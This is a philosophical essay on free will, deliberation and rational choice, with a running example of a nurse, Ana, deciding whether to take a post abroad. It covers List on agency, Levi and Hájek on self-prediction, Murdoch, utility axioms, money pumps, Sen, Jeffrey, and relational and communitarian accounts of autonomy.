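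List decides whether a system meets the conditions by asking whether people can explain its behaviour without treating it as an agent that chooses. If they can't, the system has free will in his sense, even if it runs on a deterministic program and is quite predictable. Someone who dislikes alcohol still chooses her drink, even though she orders a soft drink every time and her friends know in advance that she will.

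A thermostat fails the test because its mechanism explains everything it does. List says a chess computer fails too, because a fixed rule determines its next move from each position. Human beings pass, as do corporations and other well-organised groups, and other complex animals could too. An AI system would pass if it were too complex to explain adequately in purely mechanical terms. The free agent would then be the whole system, not the computer it runs on. Free will in this sense isn't enough for moral responsibility, which also requires a capacity for moral thinking.

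Some critics doubt that AI systems meet even the first condition. A language model may give contradictory answers to different users, which suggests that it has no stable beliefs. List replies, following Levinstein and Herrmann, that a model trained only to predict text might still develop internal states that represent the world, because such states would help it predict. He regards this as largely an empirical question.

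Sven Nyholm objects that machines act only as part of a collaboration in which people start, supervise and manage what they do. List grants that many systems stay idle until someone prompts them, but compares them to a hibernating animal, whose agency is only paused. He also imagines a military drone that guards a coastline for long periods and responds to threats nobody had foreseen.

The chess computer is a harder case than List allows. Its rule is to make whichever move scores best by the program's own measure, and he concedes in a footnote that someone might say this rule still describes a choice. A person playing against a strong program will also predict it much better by asking which move would be good than by tracing its calculations, so that player almost has to treat the program as an agent. A being who could follow every neuron in Ana's brain might not need to treat her as one.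 List would say that such a being would miss patterns that appear only at the level of agents, but that reply seems to support treating the chess computer as an agent too.

### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

Decision theorists have approached open options from the point of view of the person choosing. They ask whether Ana, while still deciding, can think there is, say, a 70 per cent chance that she will decline. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a model of her decision should not include such probabilities. Isaac Levi later summed up a similar view in the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

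*Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a case that makes the slogan attractive. You volunteer for a psychology experiment, and neuroscientists put a chip in your brain that controls your thoughts and behaviour. They tell you they will send you for a walk around campus at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you will go for a walk, but you haven't decided to. If you had decided to, you would also have had a view of your future, but you would have based it on your reasons for walking instead of on evidence that you were going to walk.

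Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, separates a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that a person who is choosing must regard each of her options as a serious possibility, meaning that nothing she fully believes rules it out. The strong thesis is that she should not assign any probability to her taking a particular option. She can be certain only that she will take one of them.

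His argument for the strong thesis uses a bet. Suppose Ana prefers declining the post to accepting it.

1. Someone offers her a bet that pays $100 if she declines and nothing if she accepts.
2. Ana controls both whether she buys the bet and whether she declines. At any price below $100, she can buy it, decline as she wanted to anyway, and make a profit.
3. So a fair price for the bet is the full $100.
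4. If her probability for an event is the fair price of a bet on it divided by the prize, then her probability of declining is 1. Levi takes this to mean that she is certain she will decline.
5. By the weak thesis, accepting the post is then no longer one of her options.

The same reasoning would remove every inferior option from every decision before anyone compared it with the others, so principles of rational choice would never have anything to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that Ana has probabilities for her options while she deliberates.

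Wlodek Rabinowicz objected to the second and third steps. Being willing to buy the bet *and* decline doesn't show that Ana would buy the bet on its own. If she has any doubt that she will go through with declining, it would be foolish to pay $100 for a chance of getting the same $100 back. Levi answered that she shouldn't have this doubt, because buying and declining together is by hypothesis one of the things she can choose, and she must believe that whatever she chooses will happen. If she does have doubts, she is still forecasting rather than deciding. His answer works for a decision that Ana carries out immediately, but less well for one that she makes on Sunday and has to carry out on Monday, after a phone call with the hospital abroad.

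In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects the fourth step. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If someone offered him a million dollars for falling asleep, he would lie awake until five in the morning trying, and his confidence would drop. A bet on one's own choice likewise changes the chances of that choice. So the price Ana would pay for the bet doesn't measure how confident she was, before anyone mentioned money, that she would decline.

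He also objects to the fifth step. Ana might be certain that she won't drink a glass of petrol with her dinner, but she is still able to drink it. She might also be certain that she will choose rationally without yet knowing which choice is rational, which is why she is deliberating.

James Joyce replies, as Hájek reports it, that a person who is deciding has better evidence about her choice than anyone else, because her own will produces it. Ana can feel herself leaning towards staying before she tells anybody. It would be strange if her friends could estimate the chances that she'll stay and she couldn't.

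Hájek adds that a ban on such probabilities would also rule out probabilities for some other events. Suppose he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and he knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a probability for going to Iraq, he can't have one for his wife's worrying either.

Levi's claim is more modest than his slogan. He admits that his argument depends on equating probabilities with betting rates, and says that Ana could have probabilities for her options without being incoherent, but that they would be useless to her in deciding. Even this is doubtful, because Brian Skyrms built a theory of deliberation in which an agent uses such probabilities to decide. The agent begins undecided, calculates how good each option looks, raises her probability for the better ones, and repeats this until one option has a probability of almost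 1.

Levi is right, though, that Ana would be substituting a forecast for a decision if she told herself that she would probably stay and so might as well.

Ana should consider other predictions about herself when she deliberates. Suppose she would take the post meaning to fly home every month, but knows she would probably give up the visits by spring. Ignoring this would be self-deception. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) argues against a blanket ban on using such predictions, but holds that what she would do if she were fully rational and strong-willed still has some importance of its own. So Ana should plan around her likely failure to visit without treating it as an excuse.

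None of this shows whether determinism is true. A serious possibility, in Levi's sense, is one that Ana's beliefs don't exclude. She could have two serious possibilities even if physics allowed only one future, as long as she didn't know which.

### Murdoch on what happens before the choice

The philosopher Iris Murdoch thought that people who look for freedom at the moment of decision are looking too late. In *The Idea of Perfection* (The Yale Review, 1964), she compares the view she rejects to a visit to a shop, in which the customer walks in entirely free, inspects the goods objectively, and picks one. She found this view in Stuart Hampshire's work and thought existentialists such as Sartre shared much of it.

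Murdoch's main example is a mother, M, who feels that her son has married beneath him. M finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but unpolished, pert and tiresomely juvenile. M is a very correct person, so she behaves beautifully to D and never lets her opinion show. Murdoch asks us to suppose that D has since emigrated or died, so whatever happens next happens only in M's mind.

M could hold on to her grievance. But she is capable of self-criticism, and she tells herself that she is old-fashioned, perhaps snobbish and certainly jealous, and that she should look again. Her view of D gradually changes, though her behaviour stays the same. D now seems to her "not vulgar but refreshingly simple", and youthful rather than juvenile.

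On the shop view, M has done nothing, since her conduct was faultless from the start and her thoughts led to no action. Murdoch thinks M has been morally active all along. She admits that another observer might say M was deceiving herself, perhaps because she couldn't bear to think her son had made a mistake. But M could also have been making an honest effort to see D justly. Murdoch calls this effort attention, a word she borrowed from Simone Weil.

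People can choose only among the things they see, and attention affects what they see. So when an important decision comes, Murdoch writes, "most of the business of choosing is already over". Suppose Ana has spent a year noticing how frightened her father is of the stairs, and how he saves up small pieces of news to tell her. By the time the contract arrives, leaving may hardly seem possible. If she has instead spent the year going over every unreasonable demand he ever made, staying may look like surrender.

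Murdoch accepts that this leaves people less freedom than the shop view does. People can't suddenly change what they see, so they can't suddenly change what they want. They have only slight but continual control over where they direct their attention, and she describes the exercise of freedom as a "small piecemeal business which goes on all the time". Simple choices, such as paying a bill, can still work much as the shop view describes. A person may also act on a rule before she sees the point of it, and come to see it later. But Murdoch says that in the ideal case, someone who attended properly would have no choices left to make.

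Many people will find that ideal alarming. Ruth Chang has argued that if agents only recognise reasons and follow them, their reasons dictate what they do. Stern (2022), in *How is human freedom compatible with the authority of the Good?*, defends Murdoch against this objection with the parable of the Good Samaritan, who sees an injured traveller and helps him without considering anything else. The Samaritan could have walked on if he had wanted to, but he doesn't select helping from a range of options, and it would be odd to call him unfree on that account. Stern explains that a person has already exercised her will in how she imagines other people and what she lets herself dwell on, so when she sees only one thing to do, that is partly her own doing.

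Murdoch argues convincingly that most of choosing happens before the moment of decision, but she doesn't remove the original difficulty. M looked again, and a mother with a similar upbringing might not have. We can still ask whether M could have failed to look again and whether the other mother could have done it, and the same three readings are available. Murdoch's account does show that Ana and her friend will learn more about whether Ana could have taken the post by discussing the year before the contract came than by discussing the evening she turned it down.

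## Can rational choice theory represent someone who steps back from their preferences?

A rational-choice theorist starts with the preferences Ana has when she makes her decision, after the year of attention that interested Murdoch, and works out what she will choose, or should choose, if those preferences are consistent. Whether the same theory can represent Ana asking if she ought to have those preferences depends on what it requires of her and what its numbers mean.

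### How preferences become utilities

The central result comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in 1944. It concerns preferences between gambles, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out four axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity, which now apply to gambles as well as to sure things. The others are:

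- Continuity: if an agent ranks C above B and B above A, then there is some gamble between A and C that she finds exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if she ranks B at least as high as A, then she also ranks a gamble between B and some third thing at least as high as a gamble between A and that same thing, provided the probabilities are the same.

Many people at first reject continuity, saying that no chance of death, however small, is worth accepting for $10. But the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 note, which slightly raises their chance of being killed by a car.

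Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that she always ranks gambles by their expected utility:

EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …

Here p₁ is the probability of outcome o₁, and so on. They derived the averaging from the axioms rather than assuming that people care about averages.

Suppose Ana is thinking about three outcomes. The best is going abroad while her father stays well, and the worst is going abroad and having his health collapse while she is away. Staying at home is somewhere in between. We can give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, since the two ends of the scale are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. We then offer Ana a gamble between the best and the worst, and vary the odds until she finds it exactly as good as staying. If this happens when the best outcome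 has a probability of 0.8, then:

u(staying) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

Her ranking alone would have fitted any utility for staying between 0 and 1. With this one answer, we can work out what she should do. If she thinks her father has a 70 per cent chance of staying well, going abroad has an expected utility of 0.7, so she should stay. If she finds a good carer and the chance rises to 90 per cent, she should go.

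We could also have put the worst outcome at 10 and the best at 60. Staying would then be at 50, and Ana would make all the same decisions. So we can't compare her 0.8 with anyone else's.

### Does utility describe a choice or explain it?

We worked out Ana's utilities from her preferences, so it would be circular to explain those preferences by saying that staying has a high utility. Whether a utility function explains anything depends on what a preference is.

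On Samuelson's reading, preferences are just patterns of choice, and Ana's utility function summarises them much as a curve summarises the points on a graph. Her preferences are automatically complete, because she will end up doing one thing or the other. On the other reading, a preference is a judgement that one option is better than another, and this judgement helps to cause the choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists hold the second view, though the first still has defenders, at least for empirical economics.

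Two nurses might make all the same choices, including staying in their home country, though one stays without much thought and the other stays after months of asking herself whether leaving would be desertion. If utility only describes choice, they have the same utility function, and the theory can't represent the difference between them. This may not matter to an economist forecasting how many nurses will emigrate, but that economist can't say that the second nurse stayed because staying had more utility, since this would only repeat that she chose it.

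If preferences are judgements, they can explain what she did. But judgements have a history, and people can make them well or badly, so we can ask how she came to rank her options as she does, which the axioms don't explain.

### Why circular preferences are costly

The stamp collector with circular preferences lost money partly because she never looked ahead. Suppose Ana prefers night shifts to early shifts because nights pay more, early shifts to weekend shifts because she likes her weekends free, and weekend shifts to night shifts because she likes to sleep at night. She works nights, and her manager charges a dollar for every change. If she takes each offer as it comes, she moves to weekends, then to early shifts, then back to nights, and has lost three dollars.

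If she knows all three offers are coming, she can avoid this. She can predict that she would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would lead her back to nights. She would rather keep weekends, so she pays one dollar to move to weekends and declines the second offer.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a sequence that catches her anyway. The manager makes up to three offers and stops as soon as she accepts one:

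1. Pay a dollar and keep working nights.
2. Move to earlies for free.
3. Move to weekends for free.

Ana reasons backwards. She would accept the third offer, because she prefers weekends to nights. The second offer is therefore a choice between earlies and weekends, and she would take earlies. That makes the first offer a choice between earlies and nights with a dollar less. As long as the dollar doesn't outweigh her preference for nights, she pays it. But she could have kept her night shifts for nothing by refusing all three offers.

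Gustafsson argues that something must be wrong with preferences that would lead Ana to pay knowingly for what she could have had for free. His argument doesn't require real managers to behave like this, and they rarely do.

This argument covers only strict cycles. Mongin (2012) makes the same point about the classic version in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*. Suppose someone can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but prefers three lumps to one. If he cares only about taste, his preferences violate transitivity without forming a strict cycle. Gustafsson has tried to extend the argument to such cases by using gambles.

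Gustafsson also assumes that agents don't revise their preferences during the sequence. A real nurse who had gone round the circle once would probably notice and ask herself whether pay, weekends or sleep matters most to her. The money-pump argument gives her a reason to do so, because it concludes that she ought not to have these preferences. That advice is useful only to someone who can examine and change her preferences. So theorists who use money pumps to tell people how to choose rely on a capacity that their model of the agent leaves out.

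### Options Ana can't rank

Ana may have no ranking of her career and her father, which is a different problem from having cyclic preferences. One way to check is to improve one option slightly. If she were indifferent between taking the post and staying, an extra $100 a year would make her prefer the post. If she still can't say which she prefers, she has what Gustafsson calls a preferential gap.

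A dealer might seem able to exploit this too. Suppose Ana has accepted the post. She doesn't rank it above staying, so she might swap it for staying. She also doesn't rank staying above the same post with $1,000 less pay, so she might then swap staying for that. She would end up with the post she had at the start, but with $1,000 less pay.

Ana's preferences never require her to make these swaps, whereas in the shift example she preferred each change. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports Thornley's observation that agents with incomplete preferences are safe if they never accept something they like less than an option they have already turned down. If Ana follows this rule, she won't accept the post at lower pay once she has given it up at full pay. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, developed this idea into a formal rule for choosing over time.

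Gustafsson thinks that incomplete preferences are still irrational, and he has a cleverer sequence to show it. Suppose that Ana again holds the post, and that the offers stop as soon as she accepts one:

1. Pay $100 and keep the post.
2. Pay $200 and keep the post.
3. Give up the post and stay at home.
4. Give up the post, stay at home and pay $100.

At the fourth offer she could choose either option, because she can't rank the post against staying with $100 less. So if she refuses the third offer, she might end up paying $100 to stay at home, and she can't end up with anything she ranks above staying for free. Gustafsson argues that she should therefore accept the third offer as a precaution. At the second offer, she is then choosing between staying and the post with $200 less, and could again choose either. By the same reasoning, she should accept the first offer, because she might otherwise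 pay $200 later. So she pays $100 to keep a post that she could have kept for free.

This works only if Ana ignores what she has already turned down and can't commit herself in advance to refusing everything. Gustafsson defends the first assumption by comparing past offers to sunk costs. He says an option that is gone shouldn't affect her choice among those that remain. But it seems rational for Ana to remember that she had the post for free a moment ago and refuse to pay for it now. Many decision theorists agree that rationality doesn't require completeness. They often ask only that Ana *could* fill the gaps in her ranking without becoming inconsistent.

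If preferences are just choices, Ana can't have a gap in her preferences, since she will do something. In the discussion of his article, Petersen replies that someone who picks one option over another may prefer it, be indifferent, or be unable to compare the two, and may well choose differently next time. Anyone who inferred a firm preference from Ana's first choice would then predict her second one badly.

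Theorists can represent the gaps in Ana's preferences with several utility functions instead of one. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026), which quotes the economist Robert Aumann calling completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom, proves a result of this kind. In the usual version, Ana prefers one option to another only if every function ranks it higher. A function that gives more weight to her career and one that gives more weight to her father will both rank the post at full pay above the post at lower pay, but they will rank going and staying differently. But *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) found both incomplete and intransitive preferences in the same data on people's choices, and most existing models allow only one or the other.

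On Gustafsson's milder interpretation of completeness, Ana needs only a disposition to rank any two options if she compares them. This removes the absurd demand that she carry a finished list of preferences in her head. A calculator likewise has a method for adding any two numbers without storing every sum, but that method doesn't change while it adds. When Ana asks whether leaving would be a desertion, she is partly deciding how to compare her options, so she may have no settled method for the theorist to describe.

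### Sen's commitments and Hausman's reply

In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) objected to economists using a single preference ranking to describe a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what she should do and her actual choices. Sen wrote that someone who saw no difference between these things "must be a bit of a fool".

Sen's main distinction is between sympathy and commitment. If knowing that someone is being tortured makes you ill, and you act to stop it, you act from sympathy. If knowing about it makes you no worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to stop it, you act from commitment. Ana acts from sympathy if she stays because picturing her father on the stairs would make her miserable abroad. But she might expect to be quite happy abroad and stay anyway, because she thinks it would be wrong to leave him. She then chooses the option she ranks lower for her own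 welfare, and Sen was willing to call this kind of choice counter-preferential.

Sen illustrates the difference between sympathy and commitment with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first complains, but says he would have taken the small one himself. The second asks why he is complaining, since he got the small one. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, he has lost nothing. His anger suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment, because he thought it was the decent thing to do.

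To represent such cases, Sen proposed ranking a person's preference rankings. John Harsanyi had already distinguished people's ethical preferences from their subjective ones, but *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains that this leaves open what a person should do when the two conflict. Suppose Ana has one ranking based on her own comfort, another that includes her sympathy for her father, and a third based on what she thinks is right. She can rank these three by how good it would be to act on each. She might rank the third highest and still know that she usually acts on the second.

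Sen's ranking of rankings represents much of what Ana does when she steps back. Watson's objection to Frankfurt also applies here, because a ranking of rankings is another ranking, and we can ask why it should have authority over the others. But Sen's argument still shows that a single ranking leaves out facts about Ana, which is all he needs to show.

Daniel Hausman agrees that preferences are complex, often incomplete and dependent on context, and that economists can't simply identify them with choices. But Hausman (2005) argues in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference* that economists should keep one concept of preference and study the many things that determine it. For him, a preference is a comparison that takes into account everything the person considers relevant. Ana's comfort, her sympathy and her sense of duty all affect how she ranks staying and leaving. If she stays because of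 her sense of duty, she prefers to stay, all things considered, and isn't acting against her preferences.

Much of this disagreement is about the word "preference". Sen can say that Ana acts against her ranking because he means a ranking by welfare, and Hausman can deny it because he means a ranking by everything she considers relevant. Hausman's usage is tidier, and it stops economists from inferring that people who do what they prefer must be pursuing their own good. But it also means that the theory starts only after the interesting part of Ana's deliberation is over. Her final ranking would be the same whether she had thought hard about her duty or had merely absorbed it from her aunts.

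In *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), Erik Angner argues that Hausman's definition of preference doesn't match how economists use the concept, and that they don't need an explicit definition of this kind.

### Jeffrey's smoker

In *Preference among Preferences* (1974), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey tried to represent reflection within rational choice theory. In his version of decision theory, people rank propositions, which can be true or false. "I smoke tonight" is a proposition, and so is "I prefer smoking to abstaining", so people can have preferences about their own preferences.

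Jeffrey's smoker prefers smoking to abstaining, but would prefer to prefer abstaining. If S is smoking, A is abstaining and ≻ means "is preferred to", then:

- S ≻ A
- (A ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ A)

A smoker can consistently prefer smoking and wish he preferred abstaining, because the two preferences compare different things. Suppose he values an evening with cigarettes at 5, an evening of craving them at 3, and an evening with neither cigarettes nor craving at 8. Tonight he can only choose between the first two, so he smokes. If he preferred abstaining, he could have the third.

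Rational choice theory has difficulty representing someone who wants to lose a preference that isn't unpleasant in itself. Suppose Ana prefers leaving to staying. If she came to prefer staying, she would stay, which is worse by her present ranking, so it seems she should want to keep her present preference. This problem doesn't arise for the smoker, because his preference brings cravings, which give him a reason to be rid of it apart from what it makes him do.

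Ana might have such a reason too, if she were ashamed of how much the money attracts her. Jeffrey could count her shame as one more thing that makes having the preference worse. But this treats her shame as a discomfort to be weighed against others, whereas she thinks the money doesn't deserve so much weight. Jeffrey can represent her wanting different preferences, but not her judging that her current ones are mistaken.

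A preference about preferences doesn't always involve stepping back from one's own, either. *Preference over preferences* gives the example of parents who wish their child preferred homework to television. These parents aren't reflecting on themselves.

### Dietrich and List on changing reasons

In *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, Franz Dietrich and Christian List (2013) model the reasons behind an agent's preferences. Two things determine those preferences: the set of properties that currently motivate her, and a weighing relation that ranks combinations of those properties. She compares two options by identifying which motivating properties each one has and which combination ranks higher.

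Suppose the post abroad has two properties that could motivate Ana, better pay and a better career, and staying has one, that she can care for her father. Suppose too that she ranks care above pay alone, and above career alone, but ranks pay and career together above care. Her preference then depends on which properties motivate her:

| What motivates Ana | The post offers | Staying offers | She prefers |
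|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and care | Pay | Care | Staying |
| Pay, career and care | Pay and career | Care | The post |
| Career and care | Career | Care | Staying |

At first Ana thinks only about the money and her father, so she prefers to stay. Then an old teacher visits and talks about the work she used to dream of doing. Ana has always known that the post would help her career, so she has learned nothing. But that fact now matters to her, and she prefers to go even though her weighing relation hasn't changed.

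Standard models have trouble with this because they usually hold a person's fundamental preferences fixed and attribute any change in her choices to new information. Dietrich and List (2011) argue in *A model of non-informational preference change* that this leaves out changes that come from experience or other psychological causes. Their approach also limits how preferences can change. For instance, if a new property starts to motivate Ana but neither taking the post nor staying has it, her preference between the two should stay the same.

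This model comes closer than Jeffrey's to how people reflect, because Ana's ranking changes when her reasons do. But it doesn't distinguish between the ways a property can come to motivate her. The same row of the table would describe the result whether her teacher reminded her of something important or a recruiter flattered her. To say that she reflected *well*, we would need a view about which properties ought to motivate her.

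The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a related problem about what makes a property one of the agent's reasons. Suppose you choose coffee over peppermint tea because you prefer the taste, and the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. A theorist who said the colour of the cup motivated you would still predict your choice correctly. So a model that fits people's choices may still be wrong about their reasons.

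### Does everything fit in the utility function?

Defenders of rational choice theory often answer that the utility function can include whatever a person cares about in such examples. If Ana cares about duty or about what sort of person she is, we can give that some utility.

If nothing limits this reply, it fits any choice Ana could make. We can assign a utility of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and she will have maximised utility. The same would be true if she had left or torn up the contract, so the theory can't explain why she made the choice she did.

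The axioms do rule things out once we have fixed what counts as an outcome. A famous example comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. Imagine a lottery with 100 tickets, and two separate choices:

- First choice: $2,400 for certain, or a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 tickets and nothing on the last one.
- Second choice: $2,400 on 34 tickets, or $2,500 on 33 tickets, with nothing on the rest.

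Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second. If the only outcomes are amounts of money, no utility function fits both choices. With the utility of nothing set at 0, the first choice implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second implies the reverse.

A defender can say that getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is a different outcome from just getting nothing, because it comes with regret. This removes the inconsistency and is quite plausible, since people do feel such regret. But the same move could make Ana's circular preferences about her shifts consistent, if we say that nights when she could have had weekends are a different outcome from nights when she could have had earlies. If we may always redescribe outcomes this way, nobody can ever violate transitivity, and the money-pump argument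 applies to no one.

So defenders of rational choice theory have to limit what counts as an outcome. Allowing only money or the agent's own welfare would make the theory easy to test, but false of anyone who acts from commitment and of many people who act from love.

A better restriction for predicting what people do is to settle the list of outcomes before looking at the choice and keep it for later choices. If we say that Ana turned down a gamble to avoid regret, we should expect her to avoid regret when she buys insurance too. If she doesn't, we were wrong about her. Theorists can then include duty, regret or anything else that helps predict something other than the choice that suggested it.

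That isn't enough to say which preferences are *rational*, because Ana might consistently care about silly differences. Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same if and only if it would be irrational not to be indifferent between them. He considers someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences are circular only if staying at home is the same outcome in both comparisons. But staying at home may be cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, and it isn't when the alternative is Rome. Since it is reasonable to care about being a coward, these are two different outcomes. The difference in alternatives wouldn't be enough to distinguish them by itself, because it wouldn't be reasonable to care merely about which other option was on offer.

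This seems the right kind of restriction, but we can't apply it by looking only at Ana's preferences. We also have to judge which differences it is reasonable for her to care about. Suppose her father has asked her not to go. We then have to judge whether leaving against his wishes is a different outcome from leaving with his blessing, and how much that difference should matter. Ana was already asking herself these questions when she stepped back from her wish for the money.

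## Do relationships make a person an agent?

When Ana asks herself whether leaving would be a desertion, she uses a word and an idea that she learned from other people. She probably learned from them to question herself at all. Critics of atomism conclude that her agency depends on her relationships, which could mean either of two things:

- The causal claim: people need relationships in order to become agents.
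- The constitutive claim: being an agent partly consists in standing in certain relationships.

Suppose everyone Ana knows vanishes overnight, while her mind stays as it was. She still has her agency if other people only helped to cause it, but she has lost at least some of it if being an agent is partly a matter of how she relates to other people, as being a neighbour is.

An atomist can accept the causal claim. Children need other people to raise them, but it doesn't follow that they need those relationships to remain agents. Only the constitutive claim conflicts with atomism, which is a view about what an agent is.

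It also matters whether the claim is about agency or autonomy. A slave who hides food for his children acts intentionally and for a good reason, so he is an agent, but he hardly governs his own life. Most philosophers who defend constitutive claims make them about autonomy. An atomist could agree with them and still say that the basic ability to choose and act involves nobody else.

### Relational accounts of autonomy

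Many feminist philosophers were at first suspicious of autonomy because it seemed to glorify the self-made man who needs no one. Others, such as Jennifer Nedelsky, wanted to keep the value of autonomy "while rejecting its liberal incarnation" (quoted in Baumann 2008). Nedelsky argued that relationships with parents, teachers, friends and loved ones enable people to be autonomous, not isolation.

Annette Baier argued in 1985 that people are "second persons", heirs to others who formed and cared for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* classes this as a causal view, but Baier's claim that persons are "essentially" such heirs sounds stronger. If she meant it strictly, an exact copy of Ana assembled last night would not be a person, even if it nursed patients and worried about its father just as she does. That is hard to believe. On a looser reading,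 an atomist can accept everything Baier and Nedelsky say.

Other people can also damage an adult's autonomy. Paul Benson imagined an excitable, passionate woman whose husband is a doctor. He treats her temperament as a mental illness, and she trusts him and the medical establishment that backs him. She can still reason well, but she stops believing that her judgement counts. Benson thought that autonomy requires a sense of being competent to answer for one's actions, and that she had therefore lost hers.

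*Relational Autonomy* (2000), a collection edited by Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, brought many of these arguments together. In their introduction, they distinguished procedural theories, on which any preference can be autonomous if the person reflects on it in the right way, from substantive theories, which build values into autonomy. The contributors held different theories. Susan Brison argued that autonomy requires a sufficient range of significant options, which depends on the society a person lives in. Diana Meyers focused on people whose class, race and gender pull them in different directions, and argued that an authentic self need not be unified.

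Marina Oshana defends the clearest constitutive account, in which autonomy is actual power and authority over the important matters in one's life. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, recounts Oshana's example of two women who both endorse being submissive housewives after the same kind of reflection. One could leave if she changed her mind, but the other is less autonomous because her society offers her no way out. Conversely, a competent prisoner who has just been freed is autonomous even if he longs to return to his cell.

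Oshana is right that the two housewives differ in an important way, but we could describe the difference by saying that only one of them has the opportunity to leave. Khader asks what anyone gains by calling that opportunity part of autonomy.

### Answering to other people

Andrea Westlund started from Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife, who wears the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his career, and considers her own friendships insignificant by comparison. On Harry Frankfurt's account she seems autonomous, because she wholeheartedly wants to be moved by her desire to defer.

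Westlund thinks such a wife lacks a readiness to answer for her commitments. If someone asks why she always gives way, she can only pass on her husband's reasons. Westlund contrasts two women who accept a subordinate place in a fundamentalist community. One is prepared to respond to critics, even if they never convince her, and Westlund considers only that woman autonomous.

John Christman objected that this readiness is just skill at sifting reasons. Many people need relationships to acquire such a skill, but perhaps not everyone does, so we would be left with only the causal claim. Westlund (2011), in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, replies that a deeply deferential person may be quite good at examining objections and constructing arguments, but she doesn't feel that she owes anybody an answer. An autonomous person does feel this, so she already thinks of herself as one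 responsible person among many.

This is a good answer to Christman, but it makes Westlund's account less relational than it sounds. Readiness to answer to critics concerns other people, but a castaway could have it even if no critics ever arrived. Khader classes it as an account of a person's inner dispositions for much the same reason.

In a later paper, *Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority*, Westlund makes the stronger claim that people have authority over their choices partly through powers that depend on others' recognition. Suppose Ana refuses an extra shift, but her manager puts it down to a bad mood and adds her to the rota anyway. Her refusal has had none of the effect a refusal ought to have, so recognition by others does seem to be part of the power to refuse. But the claim covers only some of what agents do. Ana can decide to spend Sunday with her father without anyone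 recognising her right to decide.

### Becoming a person through a community

Some African philosophers have made the bolder claim that a community makes someone a person. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued in 1984 that traditional African thought holds this view, drawing on the Kenyan theologian John Mbiti's formula "I am because we are". On Menkiti's account, newborn babies aren't yet full persons. They become persons by degrees as they grow up and take on obligations to others, and an adult can fail to become one.

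Menkiti seems to have thought of being a person as a moral achievement. His claim would be the strongest form of the constitutive claim if "person" simply meant "agent". But on his view, a man who neglects every duty to his family has failed as a person, and he must already be an agent because he neglected those duties intentionally.

The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye thought that Menkiti had overstated the community's role. Gyekye agreed that people are social by nature, but he held that they also have a capacity for moral judgement that the community doesn't create and that they can use to criticise its practices.

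Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher working in South Africa, has developed a theory of moral status from southern African ideas about *ubuntu* (roughly, humanity towards others). In his theory, a being has full moral status if it can take part in relationships where people identify with each other and care about each other's good. A hermit still has this capacity, so Metz can make relationships central to ethics without denying the hermit full moral status. His theory is mainly about how we should treat one another, and an atomist about agency could accept it.

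### Archer and Burkitt on the inner conversation

Sociologists have argued about how much of what people do comes from themselves and how much from society. Margaret Archer's answer centres on the "internal conversation", in which people work out what matters to them, consider how to live by it, and commit to doing so. She thinks this conversation is private and has effects of its own. For example, two nurses with the same pay and family duties may act differently because they have settled on different priorities.

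According to Dépelteau, in *Relational Thinking*, Archer rejects rational choice theory because it ignores the social conditions that exist before anybody acts. Carrigan, in *Human Beings, Social Agents and Social Actors*, quotes Archer's explanation that children start life in a social position they didn't choose. That position doesn't determine what they will become, but it makes some futures much harder to reach than others, and people have good reason to take that difficulty into account.

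Archer also thinks that some of the self comes from outside society. An infant has to deal with its own body and with physical objects before it has any social identity, and she thinks the power to reflect begins with those early experiences.

Burkitt (2016), in *Relational agency*, objects that the people in Archer's theory hardly ever deal with each other and instead think about society as if from outside it. In his reading, the theory treats even love and trust as things each partner takes a view of, when it should treat them as ways two people affect each other. Burkitt thinks people reflect within relationships. Other people's voices take part in their inner conversations, and their feelings about those people influence what they conclude. He therefore prefers to call people "interactants", who are always acting on others and being acted on by them. When he lectures, for example, he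 relies on students who listen or ask questions, on the cleaners who prepared the room, and on workers at a power station he has never seen.

Burkitt's main evidence is a study by Simon Duncan of 29 women in Britain who had partners but lived apart from them. Some wanted to move in together but couldn't, because of debts, visas or hostile relatives. Others feared being hurt again, or were thinking of their children. A third group had chosen to live apart because they valued their independence. These women look most like Archer's self-contained planners, but they often felt selfish for living apart, and some did housework for men they didn't live with.

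The study strongly suggests that these women did not plan their lives independently of their partners. Its interviews with 29 people don't show that relationships constitute the women's ability to reflect, and were unlikely to settle that question. Archer could say that each woman reflected on her circumstances and reached her own conclusion.

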